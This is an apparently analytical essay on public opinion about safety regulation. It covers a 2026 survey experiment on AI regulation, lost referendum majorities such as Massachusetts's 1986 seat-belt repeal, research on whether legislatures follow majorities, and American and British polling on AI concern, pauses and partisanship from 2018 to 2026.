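The pair above comes from a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in seven countries. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose proposals stressing safety 12 percentage points more often than those stressing innovation. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

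The 12-point gap slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time, and purpose could not affect those choices. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming majority. Many people seem to have chosen without much thought. The proposal listed first won 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal nearly as much as promising safety did. The order was random, so this effect does not bias the results.

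Preferences for safety varied widely between countries:

| Country | Safety's advantage over innovation (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | ±2.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | ±1.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | ±1.5 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | ±3.4 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | ±1.8 |
| India | 3.0 | ±3.2 |
| China | 1.3 | ±1.4 |

The results for India and China fall just short of statistical significance, but both reach it if every respondent is weighted equally. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in these countries may care more about growth. That is plausible for China, where the estimate is precise and safety's advantage is below 3 points even on a generous reading. The Indian estimate is much less certain. The Indian sample included few people with little education, so some of them are weighted as heavily as 17 average respondents, and 53% of the sample failed a demanding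 test of whether they were reading the questions.

Chinese respondents were nevertheless the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. General support for regulation is evidently a poor indicator of whether people want it to put safety first. Asking people whether they agreed also invites acquiescence bias.

Every proposal in this experiment involved some regulation, and none mentioned a price or a penalty, so the results show what kind of AI regulation people prefer, not how many would accept a particular law. A conjoint experiment on climate agreements, conducted in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, did include costs, and support fell as the cost to households rose. Support was higher for agreements that imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets, so a penalty can make a rule more popular when it falls on someone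 else.

### Factors that researchers have measured but not varied

Dozens of randomised studies have found that showing people evidence that a policy works slightly increases their support for it, which is the strongest causal evidence for any factor here. Randomised studies have also found that party endorsements, stated costs and the design of a rule affect support. There are fewer of these studies, but the effects are often larger. The causal evidence for perceived risk and ideology is weaker, because researchers cannot assign people an ideology and usually measure their worries about AI without trying to change them.

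In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.6 points higher on support for regulation than similar people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. They also preferred safety more strongly in the experiment. Something else, such as a bad experience with technology at work, could cause both attitudes, so these results don't show that making people more worried would make them want more regulation. The overall correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11. Support was lowest among people who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity, which suggests that indifference lowers support more than optimism does.

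In the experiment with fearful and hopeful messages, the most frightening message did not produce the largest increase in support for regulation. This is another reason to be cautious about concluding that worry is the main reason people support it.

Left-right ideology did not predict support for AI regulation in the seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg measured it with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Someone's party may matter even if these views don't, particularly once its leaders take a position. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 Germans from June 2023. They found that support for legal requirements varied with which side people planned to vote for, and with whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The link with views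 of the EU rules is also only an association, and people who want strict rules will tend to find the existing plans too weak.

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, can also inflate an association. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for banning advanced AI with three statements, all in favour of a ban. People who tend to agree will score high on this measure and also on any statement that AI is dangerous, so the two will appear more closely related than they are. The same survey's measure of support for slowing AI down included a statement opposing such regulation, which reduces the problem.

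Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos and then ask about AI regulation, among other subjects. One video explains that technology can replace workers, another explains that it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated topic. Because the videos are assigned at random, any difference in support between the groups would show the effect of the economic argument. The registry entry lists no results yet.

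## How polled majorities fare in referendums and legislatures

Unlike participants in survey experiments, referendum voters have had weeks to hear both sides, and their answer changes the law. If 60% of people favour a rule in an early poll and 48% later vote for it, the gap gives a rough idea of how much of the early support was weakly held. Legislatures are a separate test because politicians can ignore a majority even when nobody in it has changed their mind.

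### Massachusetts repeals its seat-belt law

On 1 January 1986 Massachusetts began fining people $15 for not wearing a seat belt, though police could do so only after stopping the driver for another offence. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts’s Seat Belt Law* recounts how Jerry Williams, a Boston talk-radio host, attacked the law on air from its first day. Williams wore a belt himself but objected to the state making him do it. By mid-January, he and his allies had delivered more than 56,000 signatures calling for a referendum. About 44,000 were valid, more than the 30,754 required.

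That summer, researchers telephoned 1,046 randomly chosen adults, and 61% said they would vote for the law. Its supporters spent as much as $400,000 on publicity and recruited the ice hockey star Bobby Orr. In September, a state-sponsored study reported that deaths had fallen by 8% and serious injuries by 23%. But in November, people voted to repeal the law by 892,580 to 769,806, according to the State of Massachusetts. The share voting to keep it was 46.3%, about 15 points lower than in the survey.

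Hingson, Levenson and colleagues (1988), in *Repeal of the Massachusetts seat belt law*, questioned 80% of the same people again after the vote. Supporters and opponents had been equally likely to vote, so turnout does not explain the result. But 15% of the summer's supporters had switched and voted for repeal, while only 4% of opponents had switched the other way. If everyone who did not support the law in the summer had opposed it, the share voting to keep it would have been

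0.61 × 0.85 + 0.39 × 0.04 ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

Switching therefore explains about half of the 15-point drop. Some of the other 39% were undecided in the summer, and an earlier version of the study by Hingson, Levenson and Heeren (1987) found that undecided people were much more likely to vote against the law. But they can't account for the rest of the drop, because even if all of the 39% had voted for repeal, the loyal supporters alone would have made up 52% of the vote.

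Most of the remaining gap probably comes from people the survey missed. The researchers questioned 167 households that had refused the summer survey, and these leaned against the law. If a third of voters were people who refuse surveys, and 35% of them voted to keep the law compared with 53% of everyone else, total support would be 47%, close to the real result. People who resent being told to wear a belt may also be more likely to refuse surveys, in which case polls on this kind of rule will tend to overstate support.

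Sampling error could explain another point or two. The calculation also treats the 15% and 4% as shares of people who voted. If they are shares of everyone in each camp, including those who did not vote, switching was more common among voters and explains more of the loss.

Opponents of the law told the researchers that it infringed personal liberty and did not work. Williams had been making the liberty argument for months, and the official results are a weak test of his influence. In the four western counties, which are farthest from Boston, 55% voted to keep the law, while Boston and the counties around it voted for repeal. However, Cape Cod also voted to keep it, and western Massachusetts differs from Boston in many other ways.

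Besides Massachusetts, Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* lists Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon as states whose voters repealed a belt law.

### The second Massachusetts vote

By November 1993, 45 states had belt laws, and 62% of Americans wore belts, compared with about 32% in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts legislature passed a new belt law in early 1994, overriding Governor William Weld's veto. The fine rose to $25, but police still could not stop a driver just for being unbelted. Robert Ford, a sign painter who had campaigned with Williams in 1986, forced another referendum, though Williams did not take up his old role.

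This time the law survived by 1,240,271 votes to 844,755, according to the count published by the State of Massachusetts. Support was 59.5%, 13 points higher than in 1986, and every county voted to keep the law. Because both figures come from votes on similar laws, they are better evidence of a lasting change in opinion than most pairs of polls. Habit can explain only part of the change, since two-thirds of people in the state were still not wearing belts a few months before the law took effect. By 1994 belt laws were also normal in the rest of the country, which made comparisons to a police state harder to believe.

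The new majority did not extend to stricter enforcement. In January 2006 the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 76–74 to let police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seat belt. But in May it rejected the same bill 80–76, as Insurance Journal's *Mass. House Goes in Reverse, Nixes Primary Seat Belt Law* (2006) reports.

### Food labels and background checks

Polls have often found that about 90% of Americans want labels on genetically modified food. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required them. Support was between 61% and 67% in September polls. Then opponents began to advertise heavily, and support in one series of polls fell from 67% to 48% by mid-October. In November, 48.6% voted in favour and the measure failed.

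The opponents, led by Monsanto and large food companies, spent about $46 million, five times as much as the supporters. In their advertisements, they claimed that labels would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill and asked why the measure exempted restaurant meals, meat and dairy products. They said little in defence of modified food. Voters who wanted to know what was in their food could still conclude that the law was badly written. The next year, Washington State's voters rejected a similar measure that had early support of about 66%.

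A campaign can also lose after outspending its opponents. American federal law requires licensed dealers, but not most private sellers, to check whether a gun buyer has a disqualifying criminal record. In national polls, about 85% of Americans wanted to extend the checks to private sales. Maine and Nevada voted on measures to do so in November 2016. Everytown for Gun Safety, a group founded by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, provided most of the money for both campaigns.

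In Maine, about 60% of voters supported the measure that September, but only 48% voted for it. Supporters had spent nearly $6 million and opponents about $1 million, according to Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016). The measure covered many loans of guns as well as sales, and opponents focused on the loans. A firearms instructor told the Press Herald that he would probably have to pay $400 to borrow and return guns for his classes. Most people answering a national poll were presumably thinking of a stranger buying a gun, while many Maine voters were thinking of lending one to a friend on a hunting trip. Bloomberg's money also made it easy for opponents to present the campaign as an outsider's project.

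Nevada's measure passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* notes that polls had predicted a much larger margin. Supporters had raised more than $14 million, while the National Rifle Association (NRA) spent $4.8 million opposing the measure (Fortune, 2016). The law did not take effect. It relied on the FBI to run the background checks, the FBI declined, and Nevada's attorney general said nobody could enforce it. The state legislature passed a workable version in 2019.

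Spending can't explain all these results, because the side that spent more won in California and lost in Maine. Both campaigns against the measures found an ordinary situation in which the rule would be a nuisance, and neither had to persuade people that the danger was imaginary. Doubt is especially useful to opponents in a referendum, because voters who are unsure can keep things as they are by voting no.

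A defeat at the polls does not always prevent later regulation. Vermont's legislature passed a food-labelling law in 2014. It took effect in July 2016, and Congress quickly replaced it with a national standard that allowed companies to use a scannable code instead of words. In Maine, a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in October 2023, and the next year legislators extended background checks to advertised private sales. In 2025, 63% of Maine voters approved a measure that makes it easier for courts to take guns from people judged dangerous. According to the Maine Gun Safety Coalition's *ERPO Ballot Result Highlights*, the measure carried 12 of the state's 16 counties. The 2016 measure concerned background checks, so the higher vote in 2025 does not show how far opinion on them had moved.

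### How often legislatures follow the majority

Political scientists use two measures of whether policy follows opinion, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose support for the speed device is 55% in one state, 65% in a second and 75% in a third, and only the third requires it. Policy is responsive, because the state with the most support acted. But only one of the three states has the policy its majority wants, so policy is congruent in that state alone.

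Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, found this combination across the United States. They estimated support in each state for 39 policies on subjects including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. States were considerably more likely to have a policy where more people favoured it, yet policy matched the majority's wishes only half the time, no better than chance. Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, found a match 59% of the time on ten high-profile issues.

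Matsusaka's finding that individual legislators' votes matched public opinion 66% of the time rests on firmer evidence of opinion. He compared 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws in nine states with opinion in their own districts, which he could measure because citizens had later put those laws to a referendum. Laws that provoke a referendum are unusually controversial, though, so legislators may match opinion more or less often on ordinary bills.

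The three largest influences on congruence in Lax and Phillips's study were salience, term limits and how professional the legislature was. When voters are paying attention to an issue, politicians have more to fear from ignoring the majority and are more likely to know what it wants. But attention does not guarantee that the majority wins, as three decades of loud argument over American gun laws show. Lax and Phillips also found that policy followed a state's general ideology and ruling party too closely, so that conservative states had more conservative policies than their residents wanted, and liberal states more liberal ones.

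### Do ordinary people have any influence?

In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed changes in American federal policy between 1981 and 2002. Gilens had collected poll results on each proposal and checked whether the change happened within four years. Once he and Page accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the preferences of the average citizen seemed to make almost no difference. Newspapers reported the study as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

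"Affluent" here meant people at the 90th percentile of income, such as a household with two teachers' salaries. They usually agree with everyone else, as Bashir (2015) stressed in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, found that if middle-income people had been as successful with the proposals they strongly favoured as the affluent were with theirs, about 20 policies, or 1.1% of the total, would have turned out differently.

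Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, accepted that ordinary people often get what they want, but argued that they may get it only because richer people want it too.

To separate the two groups, Gilens had looked at the 723 proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can hide the influence of the poor. These invented numbers show how:

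| Who favours the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 40% |
| The rich | 40% | 50% |
| The poor | 60% | 35% |
| The poor | 80% | 45% |

Within each pair of proposals, an extra 20 points of support among the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. But a straight line fitted to all four rows is flat, as if the poor's views did not matter. Proposals that the rich like more pass more often for some other reason, and they also tend to have less support among the poor, so the two patterns cancel out, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

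When Enns simulated data in which rich and poor had equal influence, Gilens's method wrongly showed no influence for the poor and about three times the true influence for the rich. Enns then corrected the method, but when only one group had influence in the simulated data, the corrected method wrongly showed influence for both. The preferences of rich and poor are too similar for these data to show whom politicians follow.

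Enns found that policy change was clearly related to support among the public as a whole, even after accounting for what interest groups wanted. Public opinion mattered at least as much as the position of business groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”* (2026), asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion, since rich people still seem to have more power. Enns agreed that the very rich probably do, but polls include too few of them to measure it.

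This dispute matters little for predicting whether a popular safety rule will pass, unless the rule divides people by income. The 2014 study's more useful finding is that most proposed policy changes, even popular ones, were not adopted within four years. The adoption rate was about 30% for changes that a narrow majority of Americans wanted and about 43% for changes that 80% wanted.

### Why a large majority can wait for decades

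A bill in Congress has to get through committees, both chambers and usually the president. Party leaders also decide whether most bills get a vote, a power political scientists call agenda control. Polls from 2013 to 2019 consistently showed more than 80% support for wider background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook shooting, 54 of 100 senators voted for them, but Senate rules required 60. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 240 to 190, but the Republican leader of the Senate never brought it to a vote.

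Organised opponents fight at each of these stages because they need to win at only one. They are often also an intense minority whose votes politicians can count on. Many gun owners who told pollsters they favoured background checks still trusted the NRA's advice on candidates, so a senator who voted against the checks had little to fear even from people who disagreed with him.

Even without organised opposition, a popular measure can fail because few of its supporters care strongly about it. Most Americans approved of speed governors in Gallup's 1939 poll, yet no American law requires them in all cars today. Legislators had no reason to annoy drivers for a majority that didn't keep pressing for the law. The obstacles also reinforce each other. A bill stuck in committee gets no vote and little news coverage, so supporters seldom find out which politician to blame.

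About half of American states let citizens put a law on the ballot themselves, which gets around legislators' control over what comes to a vote. The campaign then has to keep its majority through an election, which supporters of background checks in Maine failed to do.

### What size of majority has lasted

The ballot measures for which early polls are available lost between 11 and 18 points by the time of the vote.

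| Measure | Early support | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts seat-belt law, 1986 | 61% | 46% |
| California food labels, 2012 | 61–67% | 49% |
| Washington food labels, 2013 | About 66% | 49% |
| Washington background checks, 2014 | About 70% | 59% |
| Maine background checks, 2016 | About 60% | 48% |

Judging by these five cases, a safety measure with 60% support several months before a contested vote will probably lose, one with 65% has about even odds, and one with 70% will probably pass. These odds are likely too pessimistic for an average measure, since most of these cases are well known because the lead disappeared. Five cases are also too few to set a reliable threshold.

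The early figure should come from a poll question about the measure itself. About 85% of people nationally supported background checks in principle, 37 points more than the share who voted for Maine's measure. A majority is more likely to last if respondents have already heard the cost and the main objection, or if the rule will rarely affect what they do. The food-labelling votes show that a rule on companies can still lose its majority when opponents convince people that it will raise the prices they pay.

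Public support of 70% or even 80% does not mean that Congress is likely to pass a law soon. In Gilens's data, most proposals with 80% support had not become policy four years later.

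## Polls on AI regulation, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management. The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), an Oxford University study for which YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults from its opt-in panel. In a 2017 survey for the European Commission, 88% of Europeans agreed with the same statement.

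Neither figure is strong evidence of support for a law. Respondents were only asked whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to encourage agreement (acquiescence bias), and few people would say they favour careless management. "Management" could also mean something companies do themselves. More Americans supported developing AI in 2018 than opposed it, by 41% to 22%. They were more evenly divided, by 31% to 27%, on developing machines that could do almost any job better than a typical person.

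Still, general support for some kind of control came early, as it did for car safety in Gallup's 1939 poll. When 82% of people already agree with a statement, the figure can't rise much, so to see whether opinion has changed since 2018, we have to look at harder questions that pollsters have asked more than once.

### Concern jumped in 2023

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series.

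| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost the whole rise in concern about AI came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. In less than eight months, the concerned group grew by 14 points, while the middle group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. A chart of the same figures is titled *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, which is accurate but suggests a gradual change.

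The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The margin for the difference between two surveys of that precision is about 2.5 points, so the small rise since 2025 could easily be due to chance.

The 2021 question defined AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which may have made the technology sound fairly harmless. But the result hardly changed when Pew dropped the definition in 2022, and the jump came between two surveys with identical wording.

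Part of the plateau may come from the question, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened gives the same answer both times. Answers to narrower questions have continued to change. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

Another repeated survey shows a fall and a rise rather than a plateau. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on its annual polls with Bentley University. In 2023, 40% of Americans said that AI does more harm than good. That fell to 31% in 2025 and returned to 39% in 2026. The fall suggested that Americans were getting used to AI, but Pew's figures for the same years showed no such change. Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks whether it does more harm than good, but I would not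 have expected the results to diverge this much.

The recovery in Gallup's figure was sharpest among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults also use AI the most, so familiarity has evidently not reassured them.

Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026 about AI's likely effects, its regulation and how much control people have over it. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The shares expecting it to harm the environment and school education also rose sharply, mainly because of young adults. Concern may therefore have started to climb again after June. Or it may have spread to new subjects without changing the balance of excitement and concern, which could only be settled by asking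 the earlier question about that balance again.

### What the middle answer does

Two pollsters asked similar questions in the spring of 2026 about whether AI does more harm or good, and got very different results. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May and let them answer that AI does equal amounts of each. 52% chose that answer, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, which Roser includes in his comparison of five surveys, offered no middle answer. In it, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

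If people in the two samples held the same views, removing the middle answer added 16 points to the harmful side and 25 to the good side. That would mean that people in the middle lean towards AI, if anything, and that the 9% figure overstates the public's hostility.

Some of the difference also arises because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about society. Americans are less pessimistic about themselves than about the country. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Asked about the effect on them personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of these polls, so the direction of opinion is clear, but a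 single percentage means very little without the answer options.

Questions about human extinction are just as sensitive to wording. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When YouGov asked that year about AI causing the end of humanity, only 61% of liberals, the more worried side, were concerned. The end of humanity is a more extreme outcome than a potential threat to survival, so a person can reasonably worry about only the threat.

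Polls are also hard to interpret when one answer combines several dangers. The polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to choose their top two concerns about AI, and 44% chose safety and security. That answer covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't distinguish people who worry only about scam calls from those who worry about extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. The public may therefore support a rule on what criminals can do with a chatbot more readily than one on what companies can train.

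### More regulation, or a particular rule

Three American pollsters asked about regulation in 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted between 17 February and 20 March, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Navigator Research, which has ties to progressive groups, published its figures in October in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac University conducted its September poll with its schools of computing and business.

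| Pollster and date | What people were judging | For more control | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, December 2025 | More or less regulation of AI | 60% | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Whether the government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 65% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% |
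| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More or less regulation of AI | 66% | 12% |

Only Navigator's two polls use the same question, so they are the only evidence here of a rise. Navigator usually interviews about 1,000 registered voters online. With samples of that size, a 6-point rise may barely exceed the margin of error after adjusting for weighting. Support for more regulation probably rose in 2026, but perhaps by only a point or two.

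Quinnipiac's 86% is surprising because people usually support a specific rule less than regulation in general. The answer options partly explain it. Annenberg let people say that the government had done about the right amount, and 26% did. Many of them would presumably support safety standards if the only choices were "support" and "oppose."

Support probably also depends on who would regulate AI. Quinnipiac asked about independent standards and did not mention the government. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do it, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% the AI companies. Support for a bill that gives the job to a government department could therefore start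 well below 86%.

Quinnipiac's question also lacks most of the details needed to test specific support. It mentions one possible drawback, slower development, but many people would welcome that, since most already think AI is moving too fast. It doesn't mention penalties, who would write the standards, or higher prices. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. That result is even less informative, because respondents could take "guardrails" to mean whatever they liked.

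Polls on California's SB 1047 show how much support for a bill can depend on how it is described. The bill, which legislators debated in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found clear majorities for it. In a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, pollsters warned respondents of large fines on small startups and orders from state bureaucrats, and more people opposed the bill than supported it. Most respondents probably knew nothing about the bill beyond what the pollster had just told them, so their answers are better evidence of which arguments might work than of what Californians thought.

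General support for regulation extends well beyond people who fear AI. In Annenberg's survey, 83% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said that the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. About half of American adults (49%) were using chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and demand for regulation had not fallen. Opponents of a rule therefore can't count on the spread of AI to win them support, at least not quickly.

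### Slowing AI and stopping it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said so, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September. In that poll, 64% chose "too fast", about a quarter "the right pace" and 8% "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Because both pollsters found nearly the same share saying "too fast", this is one of the more reliable figures on AI.

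People who think AI is developing too fast may favor different remedies. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. So 77% wanted some restraint, but most of them chose a slowdown over a conditional halt.

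Other polls have found much more support for stopping. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, YouGov found 69% in favour of a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a different question that month and found 51% in favour. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, in which 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it.

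These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's 30%. When a poll offers only a pause or no pause, people who want AI development to slow down have to choose the pause, but many of them prefer slowing down when that is an option. It is also easier to support a ban on superhuman AI, which most people think of as something in the future, than a ban on "powerful AI systems", which could include chatbots they already use. Campaigners for a halt will cite the higher figures and AI companies the lower ones. The 30% figure is probably the better guide to support for a bill that would stop development outright while Congress is also considering bills that would only slow it.

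### How much people care

AI was a low priority for Americans until the second half of 2026. Navigator asks people to select the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share who included AI was:

| Date | AI among top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

AI rose 4 points in Navigator's polls over eight months, then another 10 points in the next two. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so even the 5-point monthly increases are larger than the margin of error. No other issue on Navigator's list gained as much during the year. The rise followed a summer of AI accidents and political argument.

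Over the same ten months, the issue's salience tripled, but the share wanting more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. A large majority likewise supported exhaust controls in the 1960s before pollution became a priority.

AI still ranks well below the top issues. In October, 21% chose it, the same share as for crime and taxes, compared with 41% for healthcare, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 61% for inflation and the cost of living. Respondents chose five issues from a list that included AI, and far fewer would probably mention it if asked to name the country's biggest problem without a list. But the 21% leaves out some people who worry about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it may choose "jobs and the economy" instead.

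Polls that ask about AI by itself give a very different impression. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be high priorities in the government's approach to AI. In Quinnipiac's, 74% called guardrails very important. Neither question asked people to weigh AI against other concerns, such as grocery bills. A senator would probably be wrong to read these figures as a threat to her seat, though less wrong in October 2026 than in December 2025.

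No pollster in this group asked whether people would change their vote because of AI. Many voters would have had trouble choosing a party on that basis. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, and 21% trusted the Republican Party more.

### The parties move apart

Concern about AI used to be more common among Republicans than Democrats. In Pew's 2021 survey, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 both parties were at about 50%, and in June 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar change, and Pew's questions about trust show the largest reversal.

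| Pollster | Question | Year | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| | | 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
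| | | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

In YouGov's series, worry rose by 19 points among liberals over three years and moved by one point among conservatives, who did not become less worried. A 17-point gap can open in this way while the public as a whole becomes more worried.

The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but distrust rose 6 points among Democrats and fell 7 points among Republicans. Trust in the government probably reflects who runs it. Republicans doubted its ability to regulate AI when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats doubted it more after Donald Trump replaced him.

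Majorities in both parties still want regulation, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, a gap of 13 points. Republicans who say the government has done too little are criticising a Republican administration, which is not obviously true of those who want more regulation. I think this explains much of the difference, though the surveys also used different samples and were more than six months apart. The figures for independents (72% and 56%) differ even more between the surveys, partly because Annenberg counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, which leaves few independents.

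In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and innovation. They disagreed more about harm to the environment and competition with other countries, which were partisan issues long before AI.

Annenberg tested polarisation more directly by asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. The center stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The gap is still large, as one would expect from a question that names Trump. The share of people who thought Harris would have done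 about the same as Trump is better evidence that AI has not become an ordinary party issue. It was 22% in each party on AI regulation, but only 6% or 7% on immigration.

If Democrats are following their leaders, as in Zaller's account, their concern about AI should last as long as those leaders keep expressing it. If opinion on AI now leans against the president's party, like opinion on business regulation, as Atkinson and colleagues would suggest, some of the Democrats' concern should disappear under a Democratic president, and Republicans should become more worried. Most of these series cover only one change of president, which isn't yet enough to distinguish between the two theories.

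### Britain and other countries

The best repeated survey outside the United States is by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They surveyed random samples of about 4,000 people in Britain in late 2022 and about 3,500 in the UK in late 2024. When asked what would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, 62% chose laws and regulations in the first survey and 72% in the second. The increase is far larger than sampling error would produce, although the second survey included Northern Ireland and the first did not.

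The British question measures whether people find regulation reassuring, which is not quite the same as supporting a law, since a person could find regulation reassuring and still think a particular bill too expensive. A question in the second survey came closer to naming a power, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Nearly everyone wants regulators to be able to withdraw dangerous products, so this resembles American support for guardrails more than support for any contested rule. Two surveys are also too few to show whether the 10-point rise came suddenly in 2023, as the rise in American concern did, or gradually.

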